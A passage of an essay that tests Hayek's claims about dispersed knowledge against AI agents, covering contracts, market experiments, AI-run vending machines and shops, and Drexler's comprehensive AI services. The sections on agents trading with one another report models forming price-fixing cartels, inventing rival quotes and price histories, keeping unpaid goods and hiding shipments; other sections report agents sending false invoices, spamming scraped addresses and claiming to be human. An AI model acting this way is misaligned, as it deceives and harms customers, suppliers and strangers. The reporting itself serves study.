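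*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract for a model would have to set the right reward for every possible answer to every possible input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but there are still too many to list.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are most interested in why incomplete contracts work for people. Their example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It trained in an empty room and its reward doesn't cover vases, so it knocks over a vase in its path. A human mover whose contract also covers only boxes will walk around the vase, because she knows that courts and shared norms add implied terms to the contract. If she knocked the vase over, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

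Developers couldn't solve this by adding a penalty for broken vases. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to the people waiting for treatment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider listing all of a community's norms as impossible as writing a complete contract, and they conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on norms from outside the reward function, as the mover does.

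This complicates Hayek's reply. The contract spares the mover from learning her client's business, but it works because she already knows much about what people value and what a court would consider reasonable. The shopkeeper also knows this from growing up among people, so we easily overlook it when we say that she needs to know only her stock and her invoices. An AI that relied on contracts might need little knowledge of mines or harvests but broad knowledge of human norms. It could manage with less if it asked someone whenever a case was unclear, but it would still have to recognize the unclear cases.

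Economists have studied other ways to deal with the gaps, and some of them make an agent less narrow. One is to give the agent ownership. If the pump maker can't specify everything that makes a workshop valuable, she can sell it to the person who runs it, who then has reason to care about its whole value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI, in which developers might reward a system that tags photographs on a social network partly for the network's size, its advertising revenue or the absence of bad publicity. The system would then have a reason to avoid offensive tags that nobody had thought to forbid, but also a reason to influence advertisers and journalists, which makes confinement harder.

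Another remedy is to weaken the incentive. If an employer can measure only one part of a job, paying generously for that part draws effort away from the rest. A repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to invent faults, so a flat wage may work better. Likewise, an AI developer may do better to reward a self-driving car less for speed if courtesy toward other drivers is hard to score. This keeps the agent's goals modest but sacrifices some performance on the task that the developer can measure.

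### When one party is an AI agent

Suppose the pump maker tells an AI agent to keep her supplied with shafts, and it signs a contract for 50,000 of them over five years. If a human clerk had signed it, a court would ask whether the clerk had the authority to do so, or appeared to have it. Hadfield and Koh think such rules will be hard to apply to AI agents, because users give them increasingly general instructions, such as to make $1 million. It is also unclear how reliably users will be able to limit what an agent does. Few legal systems hold people liable for things they could not have foreseen or prevented.

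The liability rule determines who has to know about the agent. If the contract binds the pump maker, the machine shop can ignore how her agent works, as it would ignore a clerk's state of mind, but she has to understand the agent well enough to trust it. If she can disown the contract, every shop that receives an order has to investigate the agent, and contracts become much less useful as a substitute for knowledge.

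Either way, the shop has to know whose agent it is dealing with. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an institution that governments had to build. In the fourth century BCE, the Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames to collect taxes, and firms today must register with a state before they can sue in its courts. When Hadfield and Koh wrote in September 2025, AI agents had no such system. One solution is to register each agent to a person or company that answers for everything the agent does. Another is to let agents sue and be sued in their own names, as corporations can. An agent would then need assets for a court to seize, and the shop would want to know how much the agent had.

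Reputation also requires a lasting identity. Suppose the shop could save $900 by using cheaper steel, but would lose $400 a year in profit if its customers found out. It has a reason to be honest if it expects to stay in business for more than a couple of years. An AI agent that could register under a new name for $50 would risk only that $50 and the time needed to win new customers. Records can also be false. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which participants can manipulate their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if participants are long-lived, but sometimes survives if they stay for a moderate time. Perfect records aren't obviously best either, since a permanent blacklist would also punish an agent for an accident.

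Enforcement is harder still, because many of the penalties that keep the human mover away from the vase, such as shame or the loss of a job, may have no effect on software. A fine affects an agent's behavior only if its goals or its owner's decisions depend on the money. Hadfield and Koh note that informal agreements between people usually rely on payments, while developers typically train agents toward narrow targets such as the number of customers served. Such an agent has no use for compensation, so its partners can't easily reward it for being flexible.

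Governments could require licences for AI agents, as they do for doctors. Hadfield and Koh suggest special training for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure, and perhaps a rule that agents may trade only on approved platforms. A machine shop could then check the licence and ignore everything else, as long as agents can't act outside their permissions. But the licence would be only as reliable as the test for granting it. A regulator can judge a car by testing the finished product, but Hadfield and Koh argue that judging an advanced AI model also requires access to its training data and methods, which companies keep secret. They add that AI firms might manipulate what they disclose, as financial firms tend to game regulators' stress tests.

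AI agents that are copies of one model can all make the same mistake, which human buyers rarely do. Suppose 1,000 people let AI agents shop for them, and each agent typically buys one unit too many or too few of some product. If the mistakes are independent, they mostly cancel out and total demand is typically off by about 32 units, but if all the agents make the same mistake, it is off by 1,000. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices could then stop reflecting what people want. A manufacturer that relied on the price, as Hayek's tin users do, would make the wrong amount without any sign of the error.

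## How well people, programs and AI agents trade with little knowledge

Economists can test Hayek's claim that traders need to know very little. Since the 1940s they have set up small markets, kept most of the information from the traders and measured how much the traders gained. The first traders were students. Later ones were programs that bid at random, and the latest are AI agents that run a shop and have a bank account.

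These experiments measure the efficiency of the whole market and the performance of one trader in it. The six-person market described earlier shows the difference. Its buyers value a good at $3, $2 and $1, and its sellers can supply it for $0, $1 and $2. If the $3 and $2 buyers trade with the $0 and $1 sellers, the total gain is $4, the most possible. Suppose instead that the $1 buyer trades with the $0 seller first, and the $3 buyer then trades with the $1 seller. These two trades gain $1 and $2, and nobody else can trade at a profit, so the market achieves $3 of the possible $4, an efficiency of 75%.

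The price at which people trade doesn't affect this figure. When the $3 buyer trades with the $0 seller, they gain $3 between them whether she pays 20 cents or $2.80, but her share is $2.80 in the first case and 20 cents in the second. A market can therefore be perfectly efficient even if some of its traders bargain badly, and a high efficiency score is no evidence that any of them trades especially well.

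### Students with private numbers

The economist Edward Chamberlin ran a classroom market in 1948 in which students walked around and haggled in pairs, and their prices differed from the equilibrium price. Vernon Smith later changed the rules so that each buyer receives a card with a value and each seller a card with a cost, and nobody sees anyone else's card. The experimenter pays a buyer the difference between her value and the price she agrees, and pays a seller the difference between the price and his cost. Buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and anyone may accept an offer at any time. Economists call this a double auction. After a few minutes the market closes, then reopens with the same cards.

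In the results Smith published in 1962, prices and quantities came close to the theoretical equilibrium. The public offers make this possible without traders having to know what is on each other's cards. A seller who sold her unit for 50 cents in the first round hears someone else get $1.70 and holds out for more in the second. A seller whose cost is $2 hears every trade close near $1.50 and learns that he can't sell at a profit.

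Smith (1982), in *Markets as Economizers of Information*, surveyed laboratory data to test what he called the "Hayek hypothesis". As Albrecht and his co-authors state it, people can realize the gains from trade even though information is scattered, nobody directs the market and nobody takes the price as given. They report that Smith found strong support for it. The hypothesis goes beyond the theory of the sufficient signal, which requires price-takers, because Smith's traders name their own prices and often number only a handful. Al-Ubaydli and Boettke (2012), in *Markets as economizers of information*, extended the test to field experiments.

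The hypothesis is about efficiency, though, and who earns most has little to do with individual skill. If everyone in the six-person market trades at $1.50, the $3 buyer makes $1.50 and the $2 buyer makes 50 cents because of the cards they drew. Outside events such as floods or changes of fashion cannot alter the numbers printed on the cards, so knowing about them could not help anyone. This keeps the experiment well controlled, but it also means the experiment cannot show whether wider knowledge would help in a market that such events do affect.

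### Programs that bid at random

Smith's students knew little, but they could still think about what the others were doing. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) ran double auctions among twelve "zero-intelligence" programs, which did no such thinking and picked each bid or asking price at random from 1 to 200. In one version, a buyer could not bid more than its value, and a seller could not ask less than its cost. Across five markets, programs with this rule averaged an efficiency of 98.7%, and programs without it averaged 78.3%. Business students in the same markets averaged 97.6%.

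A smaller example shows why the no-loss rule has such a large effect. Suppose a seller owns an object that is worth nothing to her, one buyer values it at $10 and another at $4. In each round, one of the buyers, picked at random, makes a random bid and the seller names a random price between $0 and $10. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the price, and otherwise another round begins. Under the no-loss rule, the $10 buyer bids up to $10 and succeeds half the time, while the $4 buyer bids up to $4 and succeeds a fifth of the time. The $10 buyer ends up with the object in about 71% of cases, and the average gain from trade is about $8.29 out of a possible $10. Without the rule, both buyers bid up to $10, each gets the object half the time, and the average gain falls to $7. Gode and Sunder's auctions favored the traders with the most to gain more strongly than this example does, because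 each new bid had to beat the best one still open.

Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, replied that efficient trades don't guarantee the right price. When supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium, and they showed how to predict the gap with simple probability. Suppose twenty sellers can each make one unit for $2, and ten buyers each value a unit at $6. Because there are more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down to $2. But random sellers ask anything from $2 to $10, and random buyers bid anything up to $6. If each pair trades at the midpoint whenever the bid is at least the ask, the average price is $4. All ten buyers get a unit, so the market is 100% efficient even though the average price is twice the equilibrium price.

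This is a serious defect for Hayek's purposes, because his prices are supposed to inform people who are not present. An investor who saw units that cost $2 to make selling for $4 might build another factory, even though half of the existing sellers have no customers.

Other economists objected that the no-loss rule belongs to the traders, not the market. A program that never bids above its value has to know what the good is worth to it and refuse bad deals, which takes a little local knowledge. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeats the experiment and traces the result to an auction rule that earlier readers had missed. The rule cancels all open offers after every trade, and everyone then has to make a new one. So traders who know this little need well-chosen market rules to trade efficiently.

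Random bidding is also a poor way to make money. Suppose a buyer values an object at $10 and a seller names random prices up to $10. If the buyer bids at random and pays the seller's price whenever his bid covers it, he pays about $3.33 on average and keeps $6.67. If he waits for a price below $2, he pays about $1 and keeps $9. The market is 100% efficient either way. The patient buyer did better because he knew that this seller's prices jump around, which is knowledge only about the seller.

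Dave Cliff built a little of this patience into a program called Zero-Intelligence Plus, or ZIP. Suppose a ZIP seller with a cost of $2 is asking $3. If a sale occurs at $3.50, the program raises its price somewhat, and if a rival sells at $2.60 while it sells nothing, it lowers its price somewhat. Cliff recounts in *ZIP60* that ZIP traders outperformed the humans in experiments that mixed people and programs. In *Exhaustive Testing of Trader-agents in Realistically Dynamic Continuous Double Auction Markets*, he analyzed more than 3.4 million simulated sessions in which supply and demand kept shifting, and found that simpler strategies routinely beat the program that researchers had considered the best.

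ZIP is the clearest experimental case of a trader that excels with little knowledge. It uses only its own cost and the latest offers, and it beats people who know far more about the world. But it does so in Smith's kind of market, where the offers contain all the useful information and a program's speed and attention give it a large advantage.

### Sardines on the Kerala coast

Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007) studied fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, as mobile phones spread there between 1997 and 2001. Fishermen sold their sardines at beach auctions in the morning, and a boat rarely had time to try a second beach before the fish spoiled. Without phones, they could not find out what buyers elsewhere would pay. Bayesian Heresy's *How the Mobile Phone brought down the price of Fish* (2007), quoting a summary in *The Economist*, reports that on January 14, 1997, eleven fishermen at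 Badagara beach threw away their catch while 27 buyers at markets within 15 kilometers would have bought it. On average, 5 to 8% of the catch went to waste.

Phone coverage reached different stretches of the coast at different times, so Jensen could compare beaches that had it with beaches still without it. He surveyed 15 markets. Where fishermen and wholesalers took up phones, price differences between beaches shrank dramatically and the waste disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% and consumers paid about 4% less. Jensen described the result as near-perfect adherence to the law of one price, under which prices in two places differ by no more than the cost of moving goods between them.

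Hayek's admirers have good reason to like this study. A fisherman who phones three beaches learns three prices without learning why one beach is short of fish that morning, which he doesn't need to know. But he had been making poor decisions with local knowledge alone, and they improved when he got information from outside his own harbor, which Hayek had also insisted people need.

How much a fisherman gains from a phone depends on how many others have one. Suppose sardines fetch 4 rupees a kilo at his home beach and 7 at the next one, he has 200 kilos on board, and the detour costs 250 rupees in fuel. He earns an extra 350 rupees by going. Once every boat has a phone, boats divide themselves between the beaches until the gap in price is about 1.25 rupees a kilo, the cost of the fuel, and the detour earns nothing extra. The coast as a whole does better than before, but the call no longer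 puts anyone ahead of the next boat. (Later critics disputed the study's methods and logic, and other research reached contrary conclusions, so it is less settled than its fame suggests.)

### AI agents that run a shop

The newest traders are AI agents built on language models. Training on a large part of what people have written has taught them what soda costs, when Americans buy candy and how people haggle. At the start they lack local knowledge, such as which wholesaler is honest and what a particular vending machine's customers like. The experiments therefore test how well broad knowledge makes up for missing local facts, not how little an agent can know overall and still trade well.

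Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, built a simulated vending machine for AI agents to run. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports on the first version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini usually made a profit, but every model tested had runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into what the paper calls "meltdown" loops. These breakdowns did not cluster around when a model's working memory filled up.

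In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for one simulated year and tries to make as much money as it can. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches for suppliers, bargains with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, deliveries run late, and firms the agent trusts can go out of business. The figures below are averages over five or six runs, as of September 2026.

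| Model | Balance after one year | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $21 |

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in the year, or about $170 a day. This is a rough yardstick because it isn't a result that a person achieved, but the gap between it and the AI agents' results is large.

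Andon Labs found that the most successful models shared two habits. They worked at a steady rate all year and bought cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by looking for better suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did neither well. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks. It also once paid a supplier before settling the order, and the supplier turned out to have closed. If it sold the soda at $3, it made 60 cents a can. An agent that found the same can for 80 cents would have made $2.20, nearly four times as much, with the same machine and customers. This advantage resembles that of Hayek's shipper, who knows which ships have empty space.

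Real customers are harder for an agent to handle. In 2025 Anthropic let its Claude Sonnet 3.7 model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, set prices without checking what goods cost, so it sold tungsten cubes at a loss. It gave staff every discount they pressed for. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a refrigerator where employees could get one free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for about $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it also claimed to be human.

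In the second phase of the project, Anthropic largely eliminated the loss-making weeks while expanding to New York and London. It used newer models, and it also gave the agent customer records and let it see what it had paid for each item, so much of the improvement came from supplying local facts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that customers still manipulated the agent and that legal hurdles remained. In one case, an employee proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions for January. The agent was willing until someone mentioned that a 1958 federal law bans trading in onion futures.

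A similar kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* went bankrupt. According to Futurism, it began with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists set out to talk it into giving things away, and at one point produced forged papers from its board.

The most ambitious of these shops is one that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in 2026. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. The lease costs $7,500 a month for three years, so rent alone would use up the money in about 13 months. The founders say their aim is to learn where the agent fails, not to earn retail margins.

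### Agents that have to find their own customers

A vending machine comes with a location, passers-by and a list of obvious products. Two experiments tested AI agents without these advantages. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven leading models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours their combined revenue was zero, and they had spent about $2,800 on running the models and $360 on purchases. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them. Most of the agents slept most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

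In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invented fifteen businesses, including letters from Santa's world, same-day funeral programs and a translation service. All of them lost money. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of machine-written summaries from December 2026, gives the starting capital as $1,000 and the duration as 77 hours. The average loss was $203 for Anthropic's five businesses, $89 for OpenAI's and $256 for Google's. OpenAI's agents lost the least but made no sales, while Anthropic's made eleven.

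Many good businesses lose money for longer than three days. But these models are more capable than the ones that made a profit on the simulated vending machine in 2025, and they have the same vast general knowledge. That knowledge was enough to make money when somebody else had already found the customers, but not when the agents had to discover what a particular group of people would pay for, which they couldn't have learned from any price list.

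### Agents that trade with one another

In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in November 2025, AI agents acting for customers order meals or home repairs from AI agents acting for businesses. Given a good list of suitable businesses, the best models came close to the greatest possible total gain. Results worsened when the agents had to search for businesses themselves and when they had more options to consider. All the models, even those that came close to the greatest total gain, tended to accept the first offer they received, so a quick answer was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as a better one. Some models sent all their payments to sellers that manipulated them. The models are a year old, and newer ones may do better.

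Individual traders can also do well at the market's expense. Andon Labs runs a version of its test, called the Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location and can email one another. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price agreement there, after which the price of bottled water rose to $3. If the water costs the sellers $1 a bottle, and 100 people would buy it at $2 but only 60 at $3, the sellers' profit rises from $100 to $120. The 40 people who now go without valued the water at between $2 and $3, so total gains from trade fall by about $60.

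Such agreements don't always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies, and it told a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that did not exist. In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

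Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three models did not collude, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. It isn't clear how much the deceit added to their profits. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that an earlier model had become more honest and less profitable, which suggests that deceit increases profits. But Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and earned less than Opus 5.

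To lie convincingly about a rival's quote, an agent has to predict what the supplier will believe. This takes more knowledge than Hayek's "man on the spot" gets from a price, but only about one supplier and one deal.

### What the agents were missing

The table groups the AI agents' failures by what would have prevented them. Some failures fit more than one label, and for those the table gives the one that seems to matter most.

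| Case | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| First Vending-Bench | Misread delivery schedules | Misread a contract |
| First Vending-Bench | Forgot orders, fell into loops | Lost track of what it knew |
| GPT-5.1 on Vending-Bench 2 | Overpaid for soda | Missing local fact |
| GPT-5.1 on Vending-Bench 2 | Paid a closed supplier before settling the order | Missing local fact |
| Claudius | Sold tungsten cubes below cost | Missing local fact |
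| Claudius | Charged $3 for a drink that was free nearby | Had the fact, didn't act on it |
| Claudius | Gave discounts to anyone who pushed | Manipulated by customers |
| Claudius, second phase | Nearly signed an illegal onion contract | Missing wider knowledge |
| *Wall Street Journal* kiosk | Bought and gave away goods at a loss | Deceived by customers |
| Magentic Marketplace | Paid manipulative sellers | Deceived by a counterparty |
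| Bottleneck Labs | Slept, spammed and sent false invoices | Poor judgment |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Found almost no buyers | Probably missing local facts |

Only the problem with the onion contract clearly came from not knowing enough about the wider world, and instructing the agent to ask a lawyer about unusual contracts would have prevented it. Most of the other problems came from local facts, other people's dishonesty or an agent's failure to use information it already had. This fits Hayek's view that the most important knowledge in business is local.

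The evidence is weaker than the count suggests. First, these models already have a great deal of general knowledge, so it is no surprise that they seldom fail for lack of it. A system trained only on soda sales might have failed in ways that none of these did, such as not understanding why a customer wanted a refund. Second, the effects of a gap in wider knowledge are rarely recorded. When Claudius sold a cube below cost, the loss appeared in its accounts. But if an agent doesn't know that a port strike is about to make drinks expensive, its accounts won't show the profit it missed.

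The simulated shops can't settle the matter either, because a simulated year contains only the events its designers put in. A better test would run two copies of the same agent in the same real shop. One would see only the shop's own stock, sales and suppliers' quotes, and the other would also get outside news, forecasts and market data. The difference in profit, less the cost of the extra information, would show how much a shopkeeping agent gains by modeling more of the world, compared with getting better at its job. Ngo asked the same question about nanoengineering.

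## Specialized AI services or one general system

The agents that ran these shops were general language models doing narrow jobs. Hayek's account of an economy suggests a different design, in which many specialized AI systems each do one kind of work and rely on one another for the rest, as a baker relies on a miller. Nobody would have to build a system that understood everything. The engineer Eric Drexler has developed this idea in the most detail.

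Drexler first applied it to ordinary software. In 1988 he and the computer scientist Mark Miller proposed organizing computing systems as markets, which they called "agoric" after the Greek word for a marketplace. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes such a system as many small modules that provide services, each with its own resources and property rights. Parnas's modules hid their inner workings from one another but did not own resources. In Miller and Drexler's system, a module that needed storage would have to get it from another module on agreed terms. If one storage module charged 2 cents to keep a picture and another charged 3 cents, a photo program could choose the first without any information about why the second charged more. Ownership would also limit damage, since a faulty module could use up only its own resources. Miller built on the idea in his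 later work on computer security.

### Bounded services and the ability to learn

Three decades later, Drexler applied the same division of labor to advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He opposed the common picture of a single agent that improves itself, gains enormous power and pursues its own goals, and called his alternative "comprehensive AI services".

A service, in his sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Translating a letter, steering a car and proving a theorem are all services. Each has a limited purpose and uses limited time and computing power. The whole collection can still become fully general, because developing new services is itself a service. If a farmer wanted a system that recognized diseases of olive trees, some services would work out what she needed, others would design and train the system,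 and others would test it. She would get a new product without any change to the systems that built it.

This depends on separating the ability to learn a task from the ability to perform it. Drexler points out that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for doing difficult work well. The two abilities are hard to separate in people, though an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Software developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that works without learning anything more.

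The separation also makes learning faster, because developers can pool the experience of many copies. If 10,000 robotic cars each drive 30 miles a day, they collect 300,000 miles of experience daily, as much as one car would collect in about 27 years. The developers can correct a mistake that one car made, test the new version and send it to every car. Unlike Hayek's shipper, who keeps what he learns on the docks, each car sends its local experience to a center.

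### Knowing widely and acting widely

Drexler's services can know a great deal about the world. His main example is machine translation. To translate any book well, a system would need to know about psychology, history, chemistry and sport, and Drexler expects strong incentives to give it more such knowledge. But the system uses this knowledge only to translate text. Its task ends when the translation is finished, so it would gain nothing by acquiring money or making itself harder to switch off. Drexler concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behavior.

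He leaves open how many other tasks are like translation, and he gives examples of tasks that are not. In one, developers train a system with internet access to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. The system might bet that a share price will fall and then crash a power grid to make it fall. Although its goal is a single number, almost anything in the world can affect that number.

How much a system knows and how much it can do are therefore separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible.

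| | Acts in a narrow range | Acts in a wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Knows little | A chess program | A computer worm that spreads across the world through one security flaw |
| Knows a lot | Drexler's translator | A general language model with email, a bank account and orders to make money |

The third step of the whole-world modeling argument says that an agent with a model of the whole world can plan over everything in it. The translator is a problem for this step because it has much of the necessary information but cannot buy shares, and its training gave it no reason to want any. It could still do harm by shading the wording of a treaty, so Drexler's case rests on what the training rewards as well as on what the system can physically do.

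Drexler's discussion of AI advisers shows how much their behavior depends on the reward. Suppose a savings plan would earn a client $1,000 if she followed it, and she would follow it half the time after an honest explanation and 90% of the time after a frightening one. If developers score the adviser by what the client actually earns, the honest explanation scores $500 on average and the frightening one $900, so training teaches the adviser to frighten people. If they score it by what the plan would earn if the client followed it, both explanations score $1,000 and manipulation gains nothing. The adviser may understand the client's fears equally well either way, but only the first score rewards it for exploiting them. Drexler adds that competition could still favor manipulative advisers, because the most popular ones may be those that appeal to customers rather than those that help them.

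### How much work one system should do

A service that checks bridge designs seems easier to keep to its job than one that runs a country, so Drexler's proposal is reassuring only if small services can compete with large ones. Hanson saw this as the central question in the dispute and called it a question of lumpiness. A lump is a set of tasks that one system does much more efficiently than several separate systems would. Drexler's critics worry that AI will have large lumps, and that a system handling one of them might have the wrong goals.

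Hanson compares this worry with Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels's prediction that, under capitalism, a monopolist would dominate each industry and these monopolists would merge into a few firms that ran everything. Most scholars today, Hanson writes, do not think that firms would become huge even without regulation. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He adds that inexperienced programmers similarly overestimate how easily they can build a large program without much internal structure.

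He advises people who fear giant AI providers to start with the other things that make technology firms large, such as pools of shared patents, the fixed costs of obeying regulations, and taxes that apply to trade between firms but not to work within a firm.

Economies of scope also shrink as the kinds of work become less alike. A bakery can add pies cheaply because it already has an oven, but the oven doesn't lower the cost of repairing shoes. By analogy, an AI system that designs bridges should also design tunnels, but would gain little from writing songs.

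But the pattern may not hold at every level of intelligence. Hadfield and Koh argued that the limits on firms are largely human ones. If so, the history of firms is better evidence about AI systems with roughly human limits than about systems without them.

### Work that does not split cleanly

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Hanson quotes, based his objection on the history of machine learning. Engineers used to build vision and language systems from separately designed parts, but later got better results by training one system "end to end", adjusting all of it at once to turn raw input into the desired output. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems tend to arrive sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once developers could build one.

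Drexler had replied to this kind of argument in his report. He wrote that end-to-end training works on one task at a time, while general ability covers many tasks with different inputs and aims. He also thought that some skills are best learned outside the task that needs them. For example, a child chasing a ball is rare on roads but common in playgrounds, so a driving system would benefit from a model of people's behavior learned elsewhere. This is a good argument for learning from many settings, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in separate systems, since a single model trained on both roads and playgrounds would also predict the child's behavior.

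Hanson answered that even the best learned systems have a lot of structure, and that larger ones will need more. Drexler gives an example from Google's translation research, a system with thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to specialize in particular kinds of grammar and meaning, though nobody had assigned them specialties. The design allowed a model more than 1,000 times larger with little loss of efficiency.

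This supports Hanson and Drexler on the value of dividing work, but it does not help with confinement. Nobody can use a network that specializes in some turn of phrase as a separate service, or check whether it has kept to its task. Ngo had anticipated the point in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), more than two years before his conversation with Yudkowsky. He accepted that advanced AI might consist of modules, but expected modules shaped freely by training to outcompete those with roles that people could understand. He wrote that if any useful part counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one.

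Ngo also argued that many tasks are hard to divide. His example was the essay he was writing, for which he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. He did not see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the sentences.

An invented delivery firm illustrates what can go wrong. One AI service chooses its vans and another plans its routes, and the table gives the firm's daily cost for each combination of vans and routes.

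| | Routes through the city | Routes on the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Small vans | $100 | $110 |
| Large vans | $120 | $80 |

The firm now sends small vans through the city. Switching to large vans on the ring road would save $20 a day, but neither service makes a change, even though both do their jobs perfectly. The van service calculates that large vans would cost more on the city routes, and the route service calculates that the ring road would cost more with small vans.

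A coordinator could fix this by asking for all four costs and choosing the lowest, without knowing anything about vans or roads. This is close to Hayek's image of an engineer watching a few dials. But if six linked decisions had ten options each, there would be a million combinations. The coordinator could not ask about all of them, so it would need to understand the business well enough to guess which were worth checking, though this would still take far less than a model of the whole world.

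Ngo thought the danger would return in this coordinating role. He thought that combining services to perform new tasks well would require a broad understanding of the world, and that managing complicated plans would mean working over long periods. If such an overseer had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Drexler counts coordination as one of his services, and he argues that managing a chemical plant overlaps only a little with knowing the chemistry. To find the right service for a job, he suggests that a computer could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers, with similar ones close together, and pick the service nearest the task. That would help the delivery firm find a route planner, but it wouldn't help the firm decide which vans and routes to choose together.

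Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services. If so, they disagreed mainly about how well such an overseer would compete. The delivery example suggests that this depends on how closely the tasks depend on one another, so it will vary by industry.

Competition also pressures the people who supervise the services. Peter McCluskey, another critic whom Hanson quotes, considered an AI project to cure cancer. In Drexler's scheme, people would break the project into smaller goals with AI help and check that each was acceptable. McCluskey thought the checks might delay a cure by hours or months, compared with an agent working alone. Drexler replies to a similar worry by distinguishing basic AI research, which people can monitor without slowing it down, from applications that affect the world directly. A cancer cure belongs to the second group, where he expects extensive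 human involvement.

Ngo wrote that once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company would have no reason to keep her. The company might then merge its AI services into one system and tell that system to maximize shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

### One model behind many services

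In 2019 Drexler wrote of AI systems that "generality is a challenge, not a default", which was true of the systems of the time. By 2026 companies usually trained a general model first, on an enormous range of text, then adapted it to particular jobs with extra training, instructions and tools. The Claude, GPT and Grok models that ran vending machines also write computer programs and answer medical questions.

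Drexler's own report contains an early sign of the change. Google trained one translation system on 12 language pairs and made it no larger than its system for a single pair. It performed reasonably close to the best single-pair systems, so adding languages had barely reduced its performance.

The same saving on a larger scale explains why general models became the starting point. Suppose that training a specialized system for one job costs $50 million, while a general model costs $2 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each job. The general model is cheaper from the forty-first job onward, and for 500 jobs it costs $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion. These economies of scope exist because most jobs draw on the same language, arithmetic and knowledge of what people want.

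Yudkowsky made the same point when he said that an AI trained to drive red cars would learn to drive blue ones. A general model that answers questions about train times can also answer questions about medieval history because its training covered the subject, even though the job doesn't require it. This is good evidence that models acquire breadth easily, but not that excellent work requires breadth.

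Specialization can become worthwhile again once a system is in use. If the general model costs 1 cent per request and a small specialist costs a tenth of a cent, a company that spends $1 million building the specialist recovers its money after about 111 million requests. A busy translation service would handle that many, but a law firm would not. The efficient unit of work, which Hanson asked about, has turned out to be very large for learning, but for performing a job it depends on how often the job comes up and how varied it is.

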